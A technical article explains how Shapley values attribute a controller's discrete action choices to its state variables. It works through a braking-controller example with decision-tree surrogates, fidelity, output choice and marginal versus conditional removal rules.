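# Explaining a Controller's Discrete Choices with Shapley Values, and the Limits for Decision-Tree Surrogates

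## Controllers, surrogate trees and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a result among the players who jointly produced it. Machine learning researchers use it to divide one output of a model among its inputs. When the model is a controller, such as the software that decides when a vehicle brakes, the inputs are the numbers the controller observes, and the output is often the probability of an action. Each input's Shapley value measures how much that input raised or lowered the chance of the action the controller took.

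Shapley values are useful because many learned controllers are neural networks, and an engineer cannot tell from a network's weights why the vehicle braked. Another approach is to train a decision tree to copy the network and study the tree instead. The engineer can combine the two approaches by computing Shapley values on the tree.

### States, actions and policies

At each step, a controller receives a state, which is a list of numbers describing the system and its surroundings, and picks an action. Each number is a state variable, called a "feature" in much of the literature. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Actions are discrete when the controller chooses from a finite set, such as gears, and continuous when it sets a quantity such as torque.

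An automatic gearbox is a real product with all of these parts. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to shift gears in a simulated car. The state consists of vehicle speed, engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Every half second, the network chooses an action, which is one of the available gears. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The reward was lower when the car burned more fuel or when its speed was further from a target speed.

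The return is what such training tries to make large. It is the sum of all rewards from the present step *t* onwards, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A controller trained this way is called an agent, and we use the word here for any controller that a tree is meant to copy.

### Copying an agent into a tree

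A decision tree picks an action through a series of tests. In the usual form, which *MAVIPER* (2022) describes for policies, each internal node compares one state variable with a cutoff value, and each leaf, where a branch ends, holds an action. The tests a state goes through on its way to a leaf make up its decision path. A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to copy an agent's choices. It is one kind of surrogate model, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as an interpretable substitute for an opaque policy.

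The basic method in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) is to run the trained agent, log every state with the action the agent chose, and train a tree to predict the action from the state. This needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works whatever algorithm produced the agent. For ordinary trees, the researchers use CART, a long-established algorithm that builds a tree from the top down and tests one variable at a time. They also train oblique trees, whose tests compare a weighted sum of several variables with a cutoff. Oblique trees need fewer tests, but each test is harder to interpret. On a simulated moon landing with eight state variables, a tree two tests deep was enough to solve the task.

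The best-known version of the idea had a different purpose from explanation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted to prove that controllers were safe, and proofs about deep networks are very inefficient where they are feasible at all. Trees are much easier to reason about. Their algorithm, VIPER, proceeds in rounds:

1. It collects states by running a policy: the agent itself in the first round, the latest tree in every later one. The tree's mistakes lead it into states that the agent seldom reaches, and the training data should cover those too.
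2. It labels each state with the action the agent would take there, and adds the result to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It resamples the data so that states with high stakes appear more often. The stake of a state is the gap between the return the agent expects there and the return it would expect after the worst possible action.
4. It trains a tree on the resampled data with CART.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly on a version of Atari Pong whose state is a few numbers instead of an image. For a simpler toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses, but found a starting position from which it did. Lengthening the paddle slightly fixed this. Running the same check on the original network would have taken much more computation.

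Regulation is another reason to use a surrogate tree. The automotive software standard ISO 26262 has no provisions for machine learning, so carmakers still rely on look-up tables that engineers tune by hand. Laflamme and colleagues therefore converted their gear-shifting network into a tree of limited size, then converted the tree into a look-up table that fits the existing process.

How good is a copy? The usual measure is fidelity, the share of states on which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, compute it on states held back from training:

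$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of held-out states where tree and agent agree}}{\text{number of held-out states}}$$

Their agents steer small groups of drones that exchange messages, and the trees reach a fidelity of 97.9%. Trees trained on the raw observations reached only 78.2%, and the improvement came from variables the researchers designed themselves, such as the distance to the nearest target. The trees are large, with about 1,800 internal nodes each at a depth of 15. An engineer can follow a single decision path through a tree of that size but can hardly understand the whole tree, which is one reason to want a numerical summary of what mattered in a given decision.

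A surrogate's fidelity to its agent does not determine how well it performs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that one simple surrogate agreed with its agent on 82.9% of states in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and still played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree did better than the agent it copied while agreeing with it only 54.7% of the time. Bastani and colleagues had already proved that a policy with higher fidelity can perform far worse than one with lower fidelity. In a task they constructed, one policy disagrees with the agent on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task grows longer, yet earns nothing, while another disagrees on a share that does not shrink and earns almost the maximum. Performance depends on where the disagreements fall. Shapley values computed on a surrogate describe the surrogate,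 so any loss in copying also carries over to the explanations.

### A braking controller and two trees for it

A controller with two state variables is small enough to work through by hand. It observes the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is either near or far, and the speed of the vehicle, which is either fast or slow. It brakes only if the obstacle is near and the vehicle is fast. In operation it visits the four possible states with these frequencies:

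| Distance | Speed | Share of visits | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | fast | 10% | brake |
| near | slow | 30% | do not brake |
| far | fast | 40% | do not brake |
| far | slow | 20% | do not brake |

The obstacle is therefore near in 40% of visited states, the vehicle is fast in 50%, and the controller brakes in 10%.

Two different trees reproduce this behaviour exactly, so both have a fidelity of 100%. Tree 1 tests distance first, and tests speed only if the obstacle is near. Tree 2 tests speed first, and tests distance only if the vehicle is fast. Both output "brake" if the obstacle is near and the vehicle is fast, and "do not brake" otherwise.

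Which of these trees training would produce depends on how CART chooses its tests. It chooses each test by how well it separates the actions, commonly measured by Gini impurity. For a group of states in which the controller brakes in a share *p*, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the controller takes the same action in every state and highest when the actions are evenly split. To score a test, CART averages the impurity of the groups the test creates, weighted by their size.

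Testing distance puts 40% of the states in the near group, where the controller brakes a quarter of the time, and the rest in the far group, where it never brakes. The weighted impurity is 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.15. Testing speed puts half of the states in the fast group, where the controller brakes a fifth of the time, and gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With the exact frequencies, CART would choose distance, and so Tree 1, by a small margin. Some algebra shows that CART chooses speed whenever the training data contain more near-and-slow states than far-and-fast ones, which happens in about one in ten samples of 100 independently drawn states. VIPER's resampling could also lead CART to choose Tree 2, if the stakes in near-and-slow states were more than a third higher than in far-and-fast states.

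McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) study this situation in general in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, which opens with the same pair of trees, two layouts of a logical AND. They call it predictive equivalence, and it is common in practice. For COMPAS, a dataset on rearrests of people released from prison, they collected every small tree that scored close to the best achievable. They found about 12,800 such trees on average, but only about 2,100 distinct decision rules among them.

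This duplication makes a tree's layout an unreliable guide to importance. A traditional score credits each variable with the impurity its tests remove. Before any test, the braking data have an impurity of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In Tree 1, the distance test removes 0.03 and the speed test removes 0.15, so speed looks five times as important. In Tree 2, which represents the same controller, the speed test removes 0.02 and the distance test removes 0.16, so distance looks eight times as important.

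High fidelity can also be misleading in this example. A one-leaf tree that never brakes agrees with the controller on 90% of visited states but fails in every state where braking matters. More extreme cases appear in *ReShap* (2026), which measures the action agreement of several kinds of surrogate on Atari games. For one training algorithm, the recorded play in each of two games contained only one distinct action, so a surrogate that always repeated that action would score 100%.

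### The Shapley value

A coalitional game consists of a set *F* of *n* players and a function *v* that assigns a number to every subset of the players, called a coalition. *v*(*C*) is what the members of *C* achieve without the others. The problem is how to divide *v*(*F*), what the whole group achieves, among the players.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, so *v* is 1 for every coalition of two or three parties and 0 for the rest. The parties can join a coalition one at a time in six different orders. In each order, the second party to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one and receives the credit.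 Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and party C has as much power as A or B despite holding only two seats.

The general definition does the same for any game. The Shapley value of player *i* is the gain in *v* when *i* joins those who have already arrived, averaged over all *n*! orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[v(B_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(B_i(O))\big]$$

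Here *O* runs over the orders and *B*ᵢ(*O*) is the set of players who come before *i* in that order. Many orders place the same players before *i*, and grouping those orders together gives the form in which the formula usually appears:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *C* arrive before *i*. Those members can arrive in |*C*|! ways, and the players after *i* in (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! ways. With two players, each of the two possible coalitions has weight one half.

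Why average in this way and not another? The standard answer is that four requirements, or axioms, leave no other choice.

- **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to the difference between what the full group achieves and what the empty coalition achieves: $\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i(v) = v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.
- **Linearity.** If a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two: $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v)$. For a controller that follows one policy with probability α and another with probability 1 − α, the values are the corresponding mixture.
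- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition have the same value: $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ if $v(C\cup\{i\}) = v(C\cup\{j\})$ for every *C* that contains neither.
- **Nullity.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition has the value zero: $\phi_i(v) = 0$ if $v(C\cup\{i\}) = v(C)$ for every *C* without *i*.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms when efficiency takes the simple form above, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. Dividing $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$ into equal shares satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but gives a share to a player who contributes nothing. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* likewise treat the axioms as independent, so that dropping one of them allows other rules. The confusion probably comes from Shapley's original list, which had only three axioms but a stronger form of efficiency. Sobolev, in *Shapley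 value*, states that if a set of players *T* accounts for everything that any coalition achieves, then the values within *T* must add up to *v*(*T*). This version of efficiency implies nullity because it leaves nothing for a player outside *T* who contributes nothing.

Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953, in a paper now available as the book chapter *A value for n-person games* (2009). It addressed what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied the idea to machine learning in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treating the input values behind one prediction as the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties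 within that form. They named the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP became widely used after that paper and its accompanying Python library appeared, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for trees, came soon afterwards.

### The values for the near-and-fast state

Suppose the obstacle is near, the vehicle is fast, and the controller brakes. The players are the two state variables, distance and speed. A coalition is now a set of variables whose current values are treated as known, and *v* is the probability of braking given only those values.

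The controller always receives both numbers, so its policy does not define an output when one is missing. The analyst has to supply a removal rule, which defines the model's output when only a coalition of inputs is known. The rule used here keeps the known values and fills in the unknown ones from the states the controller visits, independently of the known values. Shapley values under this rule are called marginal values. Other removal rules can give different numbers for the same controller.

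With nothing known, the analyst draws a complete visited state, and the controller brakes in 10% of those, so *v*(∅) = 0.1. With only distance known, the obstacle stays near and the speed is drawn from all visited states. The vehicle is fast in half of them, so the probability of braking is 0.5. With only speed known, the vehicle stays fast and the obstacle is near in 40% of draws, so the value is 0.4. With both known, the controller always brakes, so the value is 1.

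There are two orders of arrival:

| Order | Gain from distance | Gain from speed |
|---|---|---|
| distance, then speed | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| speed, then distance | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| average | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The Shapley value is 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for speed. The calculation uses only the controller's actions and the visit frequencies, so Tree 1 and Tree 2 have the same marginal values.

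The two values add up to 0.9, although the probability of braking is 1, because the efficiency axiom requires them to sum to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅), which here is 1 − 0.1. The 0.1 is the probability of braking before anything is known about the present state. Lundberg and Lee call this the base value. It is not assigned to either variable, because it reflects how the controller behaves in general. Shapley values therefore account for the difference between this decision and the controller's average behaviour. If a controller braked in every state, its base value would be 1 and both variables would get zero.

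Distance gets more credit than speed, even though the controller needs both conditions equally, because a near obstacle is less common than a fast vehicle (40% of visits against 50%). Learning that the obstacle is near therefore raises the probability of braking more than learning that the vehicle is fast. With two variables, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their values alone, here 0.5 − 0.4. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) write in *Explainable AI for Trees* that no variable in an AND should have more credit than another. Under marginal values, the braking controller's two variables get equal credit only if near and fast are equally common.

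A simpler method would remove one variable at a time from the complete state and record the drop. Removing distance lowers the probability of braking from 1 to 0.4, a drop of 0.6, and removing speed lowers it to 0.5, a drop of 0.5. The drops add up to 1.1, more than the 0.9 to be explained, because each includes the whole effect of the two variables acting together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the opposite failure with the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so the one-at-a-time method gives both values zero credit. Their own method gives each value one eighth. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a three-quarters chance of being 1 when neither value is known, and the two eighths add up to the remaining quarter.

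Another way to read the result is to split it into separate and joint effects. In the braking example, distance alone raises the probability by 0.4 and speed alone raises it by 0.3. Together they raise it by 0.9, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. Each variable's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of this joint effect, which is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for distance and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for speed.

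Shapley values can also be negative. In the near-and-slow state, the controller does not brake. The probability of braking is 0.5 when only the distance is known and 0 when only the speed is known. The same averaging gives distance a value of 0.2 and speed a value of −0.3. The near obstacle makes braking more likely, but the low speed lowers the probability by more. The two values sum to −0.1, which is the change from the base probability of 0.1 to 0.

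## Choosing which output of the controller to explain

The values of 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for speed explain one particular number, the probability of braking. A controller has several other numbers attached to each action, and an analyst could compute Shapley values for any of them. The usual candidates answer different questions:

| Output for an action | Question its Shapley values answer |
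|---|---|
| Indicator: 1 if the controller picks the action, otherwise 0 | Which variables made this action the controller's pick? |
| Probability | Which variables raised or lowered the chance of the action? |
| Score before normalisation | Which variables raised or lowered the raw number behind that chance? |
| Q-value: the agent's estimate of its return if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards | Which variables raised or lowered that estimate? |
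| Return | Which variables, by informing the action in this state, raised or lowered what the agent goes on to earn? |

### Indicators, probabilities and scores

The braking controller always takes the same action in a given state, so the indicator of an action equals its probability. The two differ for a controller that acts partly at random. Suppose a second controller brakes 40% of the time in far-and-fast states and otherwise behaves like the first. Its most probable action is the same as the first controller's in all four states, so the indicator of that action still gives Shapley values of 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for speed in the near-and-fast state. If we explain the probability of braking instead, knowing only that the vehicle is fast now gives a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 chance of braking, and the Shapley values become 0.30 for distance and 0.44 for speed, which reverses their ranking.

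Scores can reverse the order too. A neural network with discrete actions typically computes a score *z* for each action, which can be any number, and then normalises the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

Take a third controller that gives "do not brake" a score of 0 in every state and gives braking these scores:

| State | Score for braking | Probability of braking |
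|---|---|---|
| near, fast | 2 | 88% |
| near, slow | −7 | 0.1% |
| far, fast | −4 | 1.8% |
| far, slow | −7 | 0.1% |

In the near-and-fast state, the Shapley values of the probability are 0.43 for distance and 0.35 for speed, while those of the score are 3.0 for distance and 3.9 for speed. Speed has the larger value for the score because it raises the score from −7 to −4 even when the obstacle is far away. This large increase hardly changes what the vehicle does.

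Scores can also mislead because adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change the probabilities. A variable that shifts every score equally can therefore get a large Shapley value without affecting behaviour. Scores are still useful when a probability is so close to 0 or 1 that it barely moves and an engineer wants to know how strongly the controller favours or rejects an action.

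Probabilities are also easier to read. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) reports that Zhang and colleagues, working on an agent that handles power-grid emergencies, found raw SHAP values hard to understand and had more success after converting them into probabilities. However, converting Shapley values after they are calculated does not give the Shapley values of the probability. For the third controller, any conversion that keeps the order of the values would leave speed ahead of distance.

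### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Q-values and returns concern the reward an agent receives, not the actions it chooses. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can address. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. Outcomes are the measurable consequences of that choice, especially the expected return. Predictions are estimates of those consequences, made by the agent or an outside observer.

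Behaviour, outcomes and predictions each have their own coalitional game. For behaviour, *v*(*C*) is the probability of the action under some removal rule, as in the braking example. For outcomes, *v*(*C*) is the return the agent would earn if it acted on *C* alone whenever it visited the explained state, and on full information everywhere else. For predictions, the agent's behaviour stays fixed, and *v*(*C*) is the best estimate of the return that someone could make from *C*.

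A gridworld from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows what goes wrong when an analyst mixes these up. An agent observes its coordinates *x* and *y* as it moves through a grid two cells wide and two cells high, with the goal above the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best action in every cell is North, which gives a total reward of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row.

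Suppose the analyst explains the Q-value of North in the bottom-left cell. With neither coordinate known, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four cells, so the expected value is 8.5. Learning that *y* is 1 places the agent in the bottom row and lowers the value to 8. If *x* is already known, learning *y* also lowers the value from 8.5 to 8. The Shapley value of *y* is therefore −0.5, and that of *x* is 0. The agent goes North whatever it knows about *y*, and it earns 8 from this cell in every case. Both coordinates get a Shapley value of zero if the analyst explains behaviour or outcomes instead. The −0.5 correctly reflects the lower estimate for cells in the bottom row, which are further from the goal, but it doesn't explain why the agent went North.

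The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays optimally against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets a value of zero. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent is one move from winning and the agent has to block. The opponent's two marks determine the blocking move, and they get the largest outcome values.

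In many tasks, all three explanations are non-zero and still disagree. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows road signs, each with a direction and a distance, through two junctions. At the first, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, but both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a right turn leads off the map. Each action costs 1 and arrival pays 10. The direction and the distance identify the junction equally well, so they get equal values:

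| Sign | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: return earned | Prediction: return expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, 10 miles | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| left, 2 miles | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but does not affect its reward. The sign also lowers the prediction, because the vehicle still has further to go than average. At the second junction, the sign has a large effect on the outcome, because a vehicle that could not read it would turn at random and receive an average reward of 4 instead of 9.

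The most important variable can also depend on whether the analyst explains behaviour or outcomes. In one cell of another gridworld from the 2023 paper, *x* adds more than *y* to the probability of the best action, but the two add the same amount to the return because knowing *x* also makes the worst action more likely. The probability of the best action doesn't distinguish between the alternatives, whereas the return depends on their consequences. An engineer needs the probability to explain why the vehicle braked, but needs the return to find which sensor's loss would do the most harm. Beechey and colleagues also define a version of the return explanation in which the information is missing from every state, not just the one under study, and the sensor question probably needs that version.

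Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often failed to distinguish the three. Several studies ran the SHAP package on a value function. This explains the function's predictions, but a reader could easily take the results as reasons for the agent's actions. Beechey and colleagues include in this group the power-grid work and *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021). Schreiber and colleagues trained their agent with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the Q-values, and they present the SHAP results as an explanation of the agent's policy.

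The criticism is right about a single Q-value, as the gridworld shows. It is weaker against Q-values taken together, because this kind of agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the comparison between them determines its behaviour.

### Explaining one action against another

A controller with three or more actions has a set of Shapley values for each. Let the braking controller now have three: it brakes when near and fast, accelerates when far and slow, and coasts otherwise. It then brakes in 10% of visited states, coasts in 70% and accelerates in 20%. In the near-and-fast state, the marginal values are:

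| Output | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of coasting | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Probability of accelerating | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

The columns sum to zero for any controller. Whatever coalition is known, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. A variable that joins the coalition can move probability between actions but cannot create any, so its gains cancel out. In symbols, with *v*ₐ as the game for action *a*, linearity gives

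$$\sum_a \phi_i(v_a) = \phi_i\Big(\sum_a v_a\Big) = 0$$

because the summed game is 1 for every coalition, and no player adds anything to it. Scores and Q-values do not have this property, since nothing fixes their total.

Linearity also handles questions that compare two actions. An engineer may want to know why the vehicle braked rather than coasted. The output to explain is then the difference between the two probabilities, and its Shapley values are the differences between the two sets of values:

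$$\phi_i(v_{\text{brake}} - v_{\text{coast}}) = \phi_i(v_{\text{brake}}) - \phi_i(v_{\text{coast}})$$

For distance this is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, and for speed it is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The total of 1.6 is the change in the gap between the two probabilities, from −0.6 on average (10% braking against 70% coasting) to 1 in this state. For braking rather than accelerating, the values are 0.6 for distance and 0.5 for speed.

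A comparison can remove a variable from the explanation. Beechey and colleagues give values for an agent that moves clockwise around four cells and observes the number and colour of its cell. The agent is in cell 3, which is green, and goes North. In cell 4, which is also green, it goes West.

| Action | Cell number | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| East | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| South | −0.125 | −0.125 |
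| West | −0.375 | 0.125 |

The colour contributes 0.125 to going North, but only by helping to rule out East and South. It contributes just as much to going West, so for the question "why North rather than West?" its value is zero and the cell number gets the full 1.0.

Subtracting one action's Q-value from another's also fixes part of the problem with Q-values. In the gridworld where North is always best, suppose that a move into a wall carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the agent where it was. The Q-value of North then exceeds that of East by exactly 1 in all four cells, so both coordinates correctly get zero for the difference. North's advantage over South, however, is 1 in the bottom row and 2 in the top row, so *y* gets −0.5 again. A difference between Q-values measures how much better the agent expects one action to be than another, and this can vary between cells even when the agent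 chooses the same action in all of them.

### Why an action's number is the wrong output

Software usually stores discrete actions as numbers, such as 0 for brake, 1 for coast and 2 for accelerate. A SHAP routine will accept a policy that returns such a number and explain it as if it were a quantity. When some variables are unknown, the routine averages the numbers, and the result may be meaningless. For example, an equal mix of braking and accelerating averages to 1, the number for coasting.

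Suppose that learning one variable's value moves all the probability from coasting to an even mix of braking and accelerating, whatever else is known. The mean action number is 1 before and 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 after, so the variable gets no credit even though it has completely changed the controller's behaviour. Its Shapley values for the probabilities of braking, coasting and accelerating are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which do show the change.

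The result also depends on an arbitrary numbering. For the three-action braking controller in the near-and-fast state, the numbering above gives Shapley values of −0.6 for distance and −0.5 for speed. Numbering coasting 0 and braking 1 would change these to 0.3 and 0.2, reversing both signs even though the controller is the same. Renumbering is less of a problem for gears and other actions with a natural order, but the values would still not reflect a shift from third gear to an even mix of second and fourth.

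Beechey and colleagues reject this output for discrete actions because adding such actions together has no meaning. Averaging does make sense for a continuous action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, by Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, explains the behavior of a simulated car whose action is a number from −1, the hardest deceleration, to 1, the hardest acceleration. Any average of these actions is also an action the car can take. In one state, the base value is 0.08 and the car accelerates fully, and a high speed limit makes the largest contribution, 1.45.

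Some recent work still averages action outputs. *ReShap* defines one cooperative game that averages the outputs of a deterministic policy and another that averages probabilities, and illustrates the values with two actions numbered −1 and 1. With this numbering, the mean output is twice the probability of the second action, minus 1, so each Shapley value is double the one for that probability. This equivalence fails for a video game such as Ms. Pac-Man, for which *ReShap* lists nine actions. A deterministic policy doesn't need a separate formula, because it already gives each action a probability of 0 or 1.

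### Leaf proportions in a surrogate tree

Each leaf of a surrogate tree stores the share of its training states labeled with each action, and standard software returns these shares as class probabilities. They describe the training data in that leaf, not the agent's action probabilities in any one state.

If a tree for the original two-action controller tests only distance, its near leaf gives braking a proportion of 25%, because the controller brakes in a quarter of near states. This is not the controller's probability of braking in any state. The controller always brakes in near-and-fast states and never in near-and-slow ones, and the 25% comes only from the tree grouping them together. In the near-and-fast state, the leaf proportions give distance a Shapley value of 0.15 and speed a value of 0, whereas the values for the controller itself are 0.5 and 0.4. VIPER's resampling would distort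 the proportion further. If it made near-and-fast states three times as common in the training data, the proportion would rise to 50% with no change in the controller.

Leaf proportions can also hide the agent's randomness. Suppose the agent brakes with a probability of 55% throughout a leaf, but the log records only its most probable action. Every training example in the leaf is then labeled "brake", and the proportion is 100%. If the log instead records actions sampled from the agent's probabilities, the proportion will approach 55% with enough data. A more direct remedy is to record the probabilities and train the tree to predict them, although each leaf will still hold an average over its states. If a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one action, the proportions are all 0 or 1, and the Shapley values explain the indicator of the tree's choice.

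### An early case: traffic signals at a roundabout

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, were among the first to apply SHAP to a controller with discrete actions. Their agent controls the lights at a roundabout's entries and on its circulating lanes. It observes the state of detectors in the road and chooses among 11 phases, each a combination of lights. They trained it on real traffic data with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. According to Hickling and colleagues, the agent cut cumulative waiting time to 728 seconds, from 2,594 with long fixed phases and 3,262 with short ones.

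They explained the probability of a phase, according to Beechey and colleagues' classification, so theirs is an explanation of behaviour, unlike that of Schreiber and colleagues on the same kind of problem. The findings were mostly what a traffic engineer would hope for. Hickling and colleagues report that detectors on busy approaches strongly influenced the choice of phase, while detectors on quiet approaches had little influence. *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of obstacles to using such controllers on real roads, adds that advance detectors, which sit well before the stop line, had higher values because they indicate congestion better.

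Liessner and colleagues note that the roundabout study mentioned overfitting and "unintuitive explanations" as remaining issues, but they do not say which detectors or phases were involved. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the agent had learned something strange or the method had explained a sensible agent in a strange way.

A correct explanation of a phase's probability may also not give a traffic operator the information they need. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) considers a human operator who decides whether to follow or override an agent's recommended phase. It argues that SHAP and other methods that explain a single time step miss critical operational signals, and tests this with a disruption scenario designed to reveal what they miss. A scenario built for that purpose cannot show how often the missed signals matter in practice, but the operator needs to know the consequences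 of choosing a phase, which the phase's probability does not measure.

Beechey and colleagues object to the roundabout study for a different reason. Rizzo and colleagues explained a suitable output but did not specify the distribution of states they averaged over when some detector readings were unknown. The same phase probability can yield different Shapley values under different distributions, so readers are likely to misinterpret the results.

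## Deciding how the controller acts when a variable is unknown

The removal rule includes the choice of which states to average over, and most of the literature uses one of two rules. Let *s* be the state to explain, *C* a coalition of variables, $s_C$ their values in *s*, and $\bar C$ the remaining variables. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, and $p(s')$ the share of visits that go to state *s*′.

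Under the marginal rule, which gave the values of 0.5 and 0.4, the analyst draws a visited state, overwrites the known variables with their present values, and feeds the result to the policy:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar C})$$

Under the conditional rule, the analyst keeps only the visited states that already match the known values and averages the policy over those:

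$$v_{\text{conditional}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

The marginal rule therefore uses hybrid states that combine parts of the explained state and another state, while the conditional rule uses only states that the controller visits.

The two rules agree when the state variables are independent, which is unlikely for a controller because its own actions make the variables depend on each other. If distance and speed were independent in the braking example, the vehicle would be near and fast in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of visits, but the actual share is 10%. One reason is that the controller brakes whenever the vehicle is near and fast, so the vehicle is soon near and slow.

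This changes what can be inferred from a single reading. The vehicle is fast in half of all visited states but in only a quarter of the near ones (10% out of 40%), so the conditional rule gives a braking probability of 0.25 when only distance is known. A fifth of the fast states are near (10% out of 50%), so the rule gives 0.2 when only speed is known.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking, nothing known | 0.1 | 0.1 |
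| Only distance known | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only speed known | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of distance** | **0.5** | **0.475** |
| **Shapley value of speed** | **0.4** | **0.425** |

The gap between the two variables shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. It would shrink further if the controller got out of danger faster. Suppose the policy stays the same but stronger brakes cut near-and-fast states to 1% of visits, while the vehicle is still near 40% of the time and fast 50% of the time. The conditional values become 0.498 and 0.493, and the marginal values 0.545 and 0.445. Either reading alone is then only weak evidence that the vehicle will brake, so the conditional rule assigns nearly all the credit to the combination, and the two variables share it equally.

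### A second distance sensor

So far the choice of rule has altered the numbers but not the ranking. Now give the vehicle a second distance sensor that always agrees with the first, and suppose the policy never reads it. The values for the near-and-fast state are:

| | First sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Conditional | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.533 |

The marginal values do not change, because the policy ignores the second sensor and overwriting its reading has no effect on the output. Under the conditional rule, the second sensor is as informative as the first, since an observer can infer from either one that the obstacle is near. Speed arrives before both sensors in two of the six orders and gains 0.1 each time. In the other four, at least one sensor is already known and speed gains 0.75, so its average is 0.533. A sensor gains nothing if the other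 has arrived before it, so the two split the sensor credit, which has fallen from 0.475 to 0.367. Speed is now the top variable, although the vehicle behaves as before. With ten agreeing sensors, speed would get 0.69 and each sensor 0.02.

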